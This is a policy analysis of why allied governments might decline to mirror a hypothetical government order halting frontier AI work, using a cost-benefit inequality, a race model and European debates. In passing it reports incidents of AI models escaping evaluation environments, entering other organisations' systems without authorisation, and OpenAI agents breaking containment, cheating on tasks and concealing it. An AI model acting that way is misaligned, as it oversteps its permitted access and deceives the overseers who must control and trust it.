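# Why allies might refuse to mirror an AI halt order

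## What a halt order asks of allied governments

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training, running or improving specified AI systems. The term is used in the debate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some people who build these systems think that developers could lose control of them, or that criminals could use them for large cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that governments may one day need to stop the work. A government can enforce a halt order against the companies, laboratories and data centres within its reach, but projects in other countries can continue unless the governments there act too.

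An ally mirrors a halt order when it issues a matching order under its own law, rather than enforcing the foreign one. If the United States halted frontier training and France mirrored the order, French companies would be obeying a French order, French courts would hear their complaints, and the French government could end the halt whenever it chose. The issuing state (the one that halts first and asks others to follow) can persuade, pay or threaten an ally, but it cannot make the decision for it.

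No government had issued a general halt order by early December 2026, so no ally has yet had to answer a request to mirror one. It is still fairly clear what such a request would involve, because companies have voluntarily stopped parts of their work and policy analysts have begun to describe what slowing the rest would require.

### What the order might cover

AI development consists of several activities, and a government could stop some of them and leave others alone.

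The most obvious target of a halt order is the training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Frontier training uses a very large number of chips, which makes it easier to find than most other AI work. In November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, voluntarily delayed training its next model, a small example of such a halt (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Existing models keep running during this kind of halt.

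A government could instead forbid release. Anthropic also paused the general release of its own new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A ban on release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but the developer can still use it. Such a ban would not have prevented some of the best-known incidents of 2026, because they happened during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from evaluation environments, along with testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

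Developers also use their own models internally to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. When AI does enough of this research, each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An order against automated AI research would target the source of the acceleration. It would also be the hardest kind of order to write and police, because the same chips can handle customer requests in the morning and run research agents at night, and repairing a model and improving it are often the same work.

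Even a slowdown raises this problem of definition. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that the industry would first have to settle whether a limit applies to model capabilities, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current systems and developing new ones. A government issuing a halt order must make the same choice in words a court can apply, and an ally must make a compatible one. If the issuing state banned large training runs while its ally banned only public release, a company could train its next model on the ally's territory, use it privately for research, and break neither order.

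### Why a stop in one country leaks

The simplest gap in a halt order is that foreign competitors can carry on. Leicht argues that if even one major developer stayed out of a voluntary slowdown among American companies, almost as much risk would remain as before. The same reasoning applies more strongly across borders, because the state issuing the order has no legal means of making a foreign developer comply.

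Work stopped in one country can also restart in another. Researchers can take jobs abroad and bring most of what they know with them. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are files, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Copies of commercial models may already be in foreign data centres to serve customers there.

Compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on, is harder to move, but a company can rent it over the internet. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) mentions that in November 2026 the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, to keep computing power from a rival. A halted American project could likewise rent capacity in a country whose government had not joined the halt.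 American law might still reach an American company that tried this, but it would be much harder to apply to a new foreign company that hired the same people.

Some of these leaks happen faster than others. A copy of the weights can cross a border in hours, and a rental contract might take days or weeks, but hiring a research group takes months and building a large data centre usually takes more than a year. An ally that mirrors the order six months late therefore stops only the slower leaks.

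### What the ally would have to do

An ally that agreed in principle would still have five jobs to do, and it could fail at any of them.

An allied government would need a legal power to give the order. Even the United States, the most likely country to issue a halt order, cannot take that power for granted. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that when the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026, it had to use export-control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI.

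An allied government would need to identify the projects to halt. A government usually knows its national AI companies by name. It is less likely to know what each data centre tenant is training, and the building's owner may not know either.

An allied government would have to word its own order, including the exceptions. An order that switched off existing models altogether would stop hospitals and businesses from using them, along with much of the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that extra time is now worth having because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how systems go wrong. That argument seems to support an exemption for safety research, but an exemption would give every developer a reason to describe its work as safety research.

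Checking compliance is harder still. Leicht lists three ways to check a slowdown: government agencies, inspections of companies by one another, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access to models, logs and internal messages. Singer adds that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development, which suggests that they consider the existing tools inadequate. Besides confirming that its own firms have stopped, an ally will want evidence that the issuing state's firms have stopped too, a second check that the issuing state does not face at the start.

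Finally, the ally has to decide when its halt ends. If it ties its order to the foreign one, it gives another government control over part of its industry. If it sets its own test, the two orders may end months apart, and companies still under a halt will fall behind those that have restarted. A fixed end date avoids both problems, but the danger may not have passed by then.

### Four kinds of ally

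The effect of a matching order depends on what the ally has on its territory. Most of the allies that matter to an American halt fall into four groups.

France is a challenger developer. Its leading AI company, Mistral, trains its own general-purpose models and competes with larger American companies. Mirroring a halt order would mean stopping the main work of a company that successive French governments have promoted as proof that Europe can build its own AI.

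The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control chokepoints in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and much of the equipment that chip factories use, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. An order to stop frontier training would affect these states fairly little, because they do little of it. The state issuing the order would probably want more from them, such as a ban on exporting machines or memory to countries that had refused to halt. That would slow the growth of computing power abroad but would not stop any chips already in use.

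In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres, largely for foreign companies. A Gulf government would have to direct a halt order at a data centre's owner or at a tenant with its head office in California. The order would put at risk rent, investment and the political standing that comes with hosting a technology other countries want. If the Gulf states stayed out of a halt, they would be an obvious destination for work forced out of other countries.

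Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so an American order to Alphabet might stop much of DeepMind's work without any British decision. A British order would add direct authority over DeepMind's staff and premises in London. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, could also help with the checking that other allies would struggle to do alone.

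The categories overlap. Japan and South Korea have their own AI developers, and France and the United Kingdom host data centres. A government with two of these assets might agree to stop one activity but not the other.

### The mirroring condition

A simple inequality puts the ally's considerations in one place:

p·r·L + S ≥ C + G

The ally mirrors the order if the left side is at least as large as the right. The ally estimates all the quantities itself, assuming that the issuing state has already halted.

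| Term | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| p | The ally's probability of a catastrophe if work continues | 2% |
| r | The share of that risk that the ally's own stop removes | 0.3 |
| L | The ally's loss if the catastrophe happens | 1,000 |
| S | Inducements the ally gains, or penalties it avoids, by mirroring | 0 |
| C | The direct cost of stopping | 4 |
| G | The gain the ally forgoes by not continuing while others stop | 6 |

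The inequality comes from comparing two futures. If the ally lets its firms continue, it faces an expected loss of p·L and collects the gain G. If it stops them, the expected loss shrinks to p·(1 − r)·L, and the ally pays C and receives S. Stopping is at least as good as continuing when

p·(1 − r)·L + C − S ≤ p·L − G

and moving the terms around gives the mirroring condition.

With the base-case numbers, the left side is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 + 0 = 6 and the right side is 4 + 6 = 10, so the ally refuses. Comparing the two futures gives the same result, since continuing has a net expected loss of 20 − 6 = 14 and stopping has an expected loss of 14 + 4 = 18.

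Solving for p gives the ally's action threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which it would stop:

p* = (C + G − S) / (r·L) = 10 / 300 ≈ 3.3%

This ally refuses to halt even though it sees a one-in-fifty chance of losing something worth a hundred times the whole cost of stopping, because its own stop would remove only 30% of the risk. If its stop removed all of the risk, the left side would be 20 and it would halt without any inducement. The two sides would be equal if r rose from 0.3 to 0.5, or if the issuing state offered inducements worth 4.

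The term p is the ally's own estimate, not the issuing state's. L is the loss as the ally's government values it, so a government that cares only about its own citizens will use a smaller figure than one that cares about everyone. C covers the costs the ally bears whether or not anyone else has stopped, such as idle data centres, broken contracts, compensation and inspectors' salaries. G arises only when others have stopped, because their customers, staff and investors then look for somewhere else to go.

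The value of r depends on how much dangerous work the ally hosts, how much of that work would move elsewhere, and who else continues. For one medium-sized ally, 0.3 is probably too high if large projects continue in other countries. For the Netherlands, r would be small for a ban on domestic training but could be considerably larger for a long halt to exports of lithography machines, since the whole industry depends on them.

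The condition is an organising device, not a finding. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter, so doubling L, S, C and G together does not change the result. The condition assumes that a government has one estimate of the danger, but an economics ministry and a security service may disagree about every term. It also reduces the decision to yes or no, although an ally can mirror the order in part. In that case the condition applies to each activity separately, and the same government might find a ban on release justified but not a ban on training.

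### Where matters stand

An American halt is hypothetical, because the president opposes even a slowdown. When Amodei called in September 2026 for companies and governments to slow the pace of AI, Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called fears about AI a hoax, as Garekar reports. Later that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that the people asking for brakes wanted to stop American progress while the country was ahead of China.

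The administration has taken milder steps. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an order Trump signed in June that created a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino, the companies accepted internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

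Positions have not changed since then. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They also agreed that day to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). That term is broad, and neither leader offered to stop development.

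Most of the companies that want more restraint don't support a halt either. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he also wants the US government to have the power to halt advanced development temporarily for safety reasons. The two positions are compatible if the power is for emergencies, but Congress would have to create it and a president would have to be willing to use it.

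A state other than the United States could go first. If Britain halted the frontier work on its territory, it would stop a much smaller share of the world's total than an American order would, and the United States would be the ally whose response mattered most. Trump's public remarks imply a very low p and a very high G, so Washington would probably decline to mirror a British order for the same reasons it declines to issue its own. China also seems unlikely to issue an early order. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slower pace as fearmongering. Singer thinks this reflects the rivalry with the United States more than a settled view, and that it could change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

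## What an ally gains if its own AI firms keep working

A government that refuses to mirror a halt order keeps its existing AI industry, and its companies get some months in which their strongest competitors are halted. In the mirroring condition, G is the value of those months to the ally.

### Where the gain comes from

The most direct gain is catching up. A laboratory that trails the leader keeps training while the leader has stopped, so the gap shrinks every month. Progress is also easier for it than it was for the leader, because it can copy methods the leader has already shown to work.

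New customers come more slowly, and their number depends on what the order covers. If the order stops only training, American models stay on sale, and few customers have a reason to leave until the ally's models improve. If it switches off existing models, customers need a replacement at once. In June 2026, the American ban on two Anthropic models left European banks, hospitals and public offices without them for 18 days, according to 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Such customers won't necessarily turn to a European firm. The same article describes a Mistral customer that switched to three Chinese models with downloadable weights (Qwen, GLM and Kimi), ran them on European servers and halved its costs. If China stayed outside a halt, its developers would probably win much of the business that American ones lost.

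Researchers and investors may move too. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October, 59 European scientists and business leaders complain that Europe educates many of the best AI researchers, but they too often do their best work for foreign companies. A halt in California would be a rare chance to bring some of them home. A short halt might move few people, since an engineer who owns shares in the halted company and expects work to resume in six months has good reason to wait. Investors are less patient, and a laboratory that can keep training would be one of the few places left for them to invest in new frontier models.

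Governments also care about power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. One reason, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the continent's future, is that a foreign government will hesitate to cut off a continent that holds half the world's compute. Armed forces and intelligence services also have uses for a strong model that nobody abroad can switch off. These benefits are hard to price, but a head of government may care more about them than about Mistral's sales.

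### Catching up during a six-month halt

Suppose an ally's laboratory is nine months behind the leader, and the leader stops for six. If the laboratory moves at the leader's former speed, it makes six months of progress and the gap falls to three months. If it moves at half that speed, it makes three months of progress and the gap falls to six. Counting one unit of G for each month gained, and leaving the other base-case numbers alone, gives these results:

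| Laboratory's speed during the halt | Gap afterwards | G | Action threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's former speed | 3 months | 6 | 10/300 ≈ 3.3% |
| Half that speed | 6 months | 3 | 7/300 ≈ 2.3% |
| One third of that speed | 7 months | 2 | 6/300 = 2.0% |
| No progress | 9 months | 0 | 4/300 ≈ 1.3% |

The ally in the base case puts the danger at 2%, so it refuses to mirror the order at full speed and at half speed. An inducement worth 4 would change its answer at full speed, but at half speed an inducement worth 1 would be enough. At one third of full speed, it would mirror the order without any inducement.

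A halt in the United States would slow down an ally's laboratory if it depended on American technology. The laboratory might rent American cloud servers, buy American-designed chips, or use American models to write code and produce training data. Even if the order left those services running, the American models would stop improving, and Washington could also restrict chips and cloud access.

Counting every month as equal is crude, because the month in which the laboratory catches up with the leader is probably worth more than the month in which it goes from nine months behind to eight. In a year-long halt, a laboratory working at full speed would catch up after nine months and finish three months ahead, although once it caught up it would have nobody left to copy. The gain may also fade, because a leader that restarts with more chips and staff can open the gap again. An ally that expects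 this should use a smaller G.

### How fast allied laboratories could move

The distribution of compute suggests that most allies are nearer to half speed than to full speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

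Few figures cover allies individually. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, and described the roles of the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal. Europe 2031 projects that, if current trends continue, Europe will have a share of around 5% in 2031, and countries outside Europe, China and the United States will have about 11%.

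A data centre's owner may be foreign, so location is only part of the matter. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities on its soil. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither a firm's headquarters nor its activity on a country's soil by itself gives the government control. The distinction matters for G because a foreign owner takes most of the profit from a data centre, while the host keeps the rent, the taxes and some jobs.

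Mistral is the obvious candidate to catch up. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, a newsletter essay by a supporter at Letters from Prometheus, rates its best models as somewhat behind the global leaders but ahead of everything else outside the United States and China. The nine months in the example are an assumption, not a measurement of Mistral's gap. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) gives a harsher verdict. It is an interview with Piotr Sankowski, who signed the October letter and blames national silos for holding the continent back.

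*Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral was valued at €21 billion in September and intends to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. If the company could still get the chips, that expansion during an American halt could make it more realistic to assume work at full speed.

Public plans are large by European standards. At the end of July the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched a €30 billion programme for seven AI computing centres, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is also training a frontier model that will support every official EU language. On 3 December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for more public and private investment, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). But American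 companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026. The 54 therefore want governments to include a dedicated sum for AI in the 2028–2034 EU budget now being negotiated, and warn that anything governments leave out will not exist before 2035.

### Europe's argument about staying in frontier AI

In autumn 2026, politicians and executives argued publicly over whether Europe should keep trying to build frontier models. Their disagreement is largely about how big G is, though they weren't discussing a halt.

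Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said on 16 September that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the official line treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, agrees. He thinks trying to set up a competitive frontier laboratory now is very unrealistic, and that Europe should spend its money on using the technology.

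People on this side have different reasons. An essay from VUB, a university in Brussels, argues that Europe cannot build a model that competes at the top, mainly because the best models improve in a self-reinforcing way. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, argues almost the reverse, that rivals copy frontier models too quickly for anyone to dominate for long, and that Europe should therefore concentrate on applications in its industries. The two arguments imply different values of G under a halt. G is high if leaders normally pull away, because a six-month stop is then a rare chance to catch up, but low if everyone soon converges anyway, because the ally then gains little that it wouldn't have had a year later.

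In *Build or surrender*, an essay of 15 October, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch argued for staying in AI development. He wrote that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available. He expected companies that build only applications on foreign models to end up with "leftovers". Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL adds that software firms now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, so without European models that money goes to the United States. Both men sell AI models, so their conclusions should be treated with caution, but the June ban showed that the dependence Mensch describes is real.

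An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, proposes a middle option it calls "AI latency", by analogy with a country that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but hasn't. Europe would keep enough talent, industry and computing power to build a good-enough model in a crisis. This would be the easiest position to reconcile with a halt, at least a short one, because a country can keep its engineers and data centres without training frontier models.

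An American halt would also change the argument over whether Europe should keep trying to catch up. Those who want Europe to stop trying rely on the leaders being out of reach, which becomes less true every month that the leaders stand still. Their opponents would see a matching order as a decision to freeze Europe's dependence at its present level. A government that had accepted buying American models in September might therefore find good reasons to build its own once the halt began. Von der Leyen was still concerned about the danger, and the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes a plan to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support their efforts to slow frontier AI development.

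### Why a smaller gap can raise the danger

The months an ally gains may make the next stage of development more dangerous, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it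 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

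s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if μ is at least e·n. Each extra team lowers s because a team that seldom wins has less to lose by being careless.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks: a team with capability x chooses s = x / (e·n − e + 1), up to a limit of 1. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. With μ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

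| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column here, risk rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity falls. However, adding teams can reduce risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than carelessness. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, since a larger field is less likely to have a weak and reckless winner. The effect of knowledge was unexpected. Risk is always lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, because teams that can see how close the race is know when cutting corners will help them win.

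The public case fits frontier AI best, since laboratories can test one another's released models, and in that case catching up makes disaster more likely. If a nine-month lead counts as 0.9 on the model's scale and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If an ally's laboratory gains six months during the halt, the lead is 0.3 when work resumes and the chance of disaster is 70%. The exact percentages mean little, but the ally would bear part of the extra risk and should subtract that part from what it expects to gain.

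Unlike these teams, real laboratories release many models instead of running one decisive race, and they can pause and start again. Allied governments should also have low enmity, although Mensch's fear of dependence suggests that it isn't zero. The result about knowledge complicates a verified halt, because inspectors may also learn how far each laboratory has got. But Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

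### The case that racing does not pay

In the race model, teams cut safety even though a disaster would harm them all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states would be mistaken to behave this way, even if they cared only about themselves. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing believe that the first state to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

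They describe the choice with a payoff table for two states and change it in two steps. These are the payoffs to one of the states:

| Outcome for this state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the shared risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing think it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to the case where both sides race, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely: loss of control over the AI, its misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war by the losing side, a chain of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Safety research would prevent only some of these. There would also be less time for it, since a race that doubled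 the speed of development would halve the time researchers had to study each generation of models.

A state that races alone might not keep its lead. Rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs, steal its weights or sabotage its data centres, and a slight lead may not bring domination. If the payoff for racing alone is lowered to reflect this, a state does as well by joining a rival's restraint as by racing alone.

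An ally deciding whether to mirror a halt is choosing between the top two rows, because the issuing state has already stopped. Even in the last column, racing never leaves the ally worse off than stopping, because the payoffs are equal if the rival refrains and racing is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank outcomes, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Much of their case rests instead on the argument that a state which holds back makes its rivals less likely to race.

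That point matters to an ally because the issuing state might give up its own halt if the ally's laboratories carried on. The ally's decision would then affect far more risk than the risk from work on its own territory. In the half-speed example, r would need to rise only from 0.3 to 0.35 for the ally to mirror the order.

The argument is weaker against the ordinary parts of G. Mistral's growth could bring France customers, skilled workers and some independence from Washington even if no state ever obtained a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deliberately exclude such gains from their definition of racing.

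### Allies with no frontier firms

A country without a frontier laboratory has no means of catching up, so its G is close to zero for an order against training. An American halt could still help it. Its companies could go on using existing models, its schools and regulators would get time to adjust, and the gap between it and the leaders would stop growing. Jo Caudron, a Belgian author on technology and geopolitics, would welcome such a slowdown. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* argues that countries without a leading position risk becoming the race's victims and should aim for the most useful models instead of the most powerful ones.

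However, the country gets most of these benefits from the American order whether or not it issues its own. Its own order would mainly keep displaced projects from moving in. Suppose that this removes 3% of the risk and costs 0.5 to write and enforce. With p at 2% and L at 1,000, the left side of the mirroring condition is 0.02 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so the ally mirrors the order. If a halted company offers to build a large data centre there, the ally then has a G, which can reverse the result. This makes the Gulf states a harder case than their lack of leading laboratories suggests. A long halt would also reduce demand for Korean memory chips and Dutch lithography machines, which raises C for supplier countries even where G is small.

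### Why firms lobby harder than the public

The mirroring condition adds up gains and losses for a whole country, but the people who gain from continuing are fewer and better organised than the people who bear the risk. If one unit were worth €1 billion, France in the base case would give up €6 billion in G by stopping and receive €6 billion in expected safety. That safety would be worth about €90 to each of France's roughly 68 million people, too little to make most of them write to a minister. The lost gain would fall mainly on Mistral and its employees, investors and customers, and €6 billion is more than a quarter of the company's valuation. Mistral would also know exactly what it had lost, but nobody could identify the catastrophe that an order had prevented.

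European AI companies already have a lobby, but no comparable group represents the people who would be slightly safer if Mistral stopped training. Mistral belongs to the European Tech Creators, along with Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* lists faster deregulation and easier mergers among the group's aims, and reports that critics object to its direct access to von der Leyen. SpaceDaily reported that executives from Mistral, Airbus and ASML were among 46 who asked the Commission in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules.

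Companies don't always want the same thing, though. Legora buys the models that Mistral would like to replace, and a company in that position loses little from a training halt as long as existing models keep running. Von der Leyen's September speech went against what Mistral wanted, despite the company's access to her. An ally's government is more likely to resist its AI developers when other large companies have something to gain from the halt, or when ministers believe the danger is high.

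## Different beliefs about the danger and different thresholds for stopping

A government can refuse to mirror a halt because it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Another can fully accept the issuing state's estimate of the danger and still refuse, because it would lose more than that state by stopping, or achieve less. New evidence of danger might persuade the first government, but it would do little to persuade the second, which already accepts the estimate.

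### When governments agree about the danger

Two governments can agree on every fact and still have very different action thresholds, p* = (C + G − S) / (r·L). Suppose a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 1,000 and nobody offers inducements. The issuing state hosts most of the frontier work, so its stop removes 60% of the risk it faces. The other rows describe three kinds of ally.

| State | C + G | r | Threshold p* | Decision at 2% |
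|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing state | 10 | 0.6 | 10/600 ≈ 1.7% | Halts |
| Ally with a frontier industry | 10 | 0.3 | 10/300 ≈ 3.3% | Continues |
| Ally with no frontier industry | 2 | 0.3 | 2/300 ≈ 0.7% | Halts |
| Ally that hosts almost no AI work | 2 | 0.03 | 2/30 ≈ 6.7% | Continues |

If both states put the risk at 2%, the issuing state halts and the ally with a frontier industry does not. The same happens at any shared estimate between 1.7% and 3.3%. The ally with no frontier industry has so little to lose that it would stop at less than half the issuing state's threshold, but only if stopping still removes 30% of the risk. That might be true of a country with large foreign-owned data centres and little stake in what runs in them. If stopping removes only 3% of the risk, even a cost of 2 is too much.

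The comparison overstates the case for joining the halt, because the ally decides after the issuing state has stopped. If both governments put the danger at 2% beforehand and the first halt removes 60% of it, the remaining danger is 0.8%. The ally with no frontier industry would still stop at that level, but the ally with one would be further below its threshold than before.

The value a government places on the loss affects its threshold as much as the cost does. An ally that counts only half of the 1,000, perhaps because it ignores deaths abroad, would not stop until the probability reached 6.7%.

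A negotiator could tell the two kinds of refusal apart by asking the ally what probability of danger would make it stop. An ally that puts the danger at 1% and would stop at 1.5% needs evidence that the danger is greater. An ally that puts it at 2% and would stop at 3.3% needs a less burdensome order, an inducement, or a reason to think its own halt would achieve more. Briefings about dangerous models would not change the second ally's decision unless they raised its estimate to 3.3%.

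### Why estimates differ

Much of the evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from inside American companies. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their actions. Two American nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an account of the incident, which an allied government could read, but reading a report is not the same as having the logs. Some reports also omit what an ally would most like to know. For example, Anthropic disclosed that users had tried to use Claude for research that could help to build biological weapons, but did not name the countries those users were in.

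Britain is better placed than most allies to judge the danger because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself. A government without such an institute must decide how much to trust a foreign company's description of its own product or a foreign government's summary of secret material. A cautious official might reasonably give either less weight than evidence their own staff had collected.

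Governments also listen to different experts, and the experts disagree. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 with British backing and advice from experts nominated by 30 countries, recorded that some experts thought humans losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the result would be so severe. A second edition followed in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure measures support for a policy, not how probable researchers think the danger is, and a minister could still find qualified advisers on either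 side.

France shows how the choice of adviser can matter. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT appeared and Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. France's estimate of what rules would cost changed, though this sequence doesn't prove that its estimate of the danger did. A government under that kind of pressure has a motive to find reassuring experts more convincing.

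Two governments with the same forecast can disagree because they look different distances ahead. If a 2% danger is spread evenly over ten years, a government that looks no further than a four-year term counts only 0.8 percentage points of it, while the downsides of a halt come in the first few months. The gap would close if the forecast put most of the danger in the next two years, so a dispute about the speed of AI progress may be harder to settle than one about how the systems would behave.

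Many governments also have more familiar worries about AI. People who have lost jobs or been abused online can already complain to their representatives, and so can voters in a declining economy. According to Kraus, the Group of Seven large democracies' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety" and dealt mainly with growth, energy and adoption. The same year, European participants at the Munich Security Conference worried that regulation would leave them further behind. Kraus attributes much of this shift to the Trump administration, but notes that France had begun to shift before Trump's re-election. A government that mainly fears economic decline can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still see the halt as the more immediate threat.

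### Official positions and public opinion

Official bodies rarely estimate the danger numerically, so their priorities are a rough guide to how serious they think it is. In 2025, as Kraus reports, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was newly tasked with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Several national institutes continued to test models together. The new names suggest a narrower definition of danger that still includes cyberattacks and weapons, more than a belief that the danger had passed.

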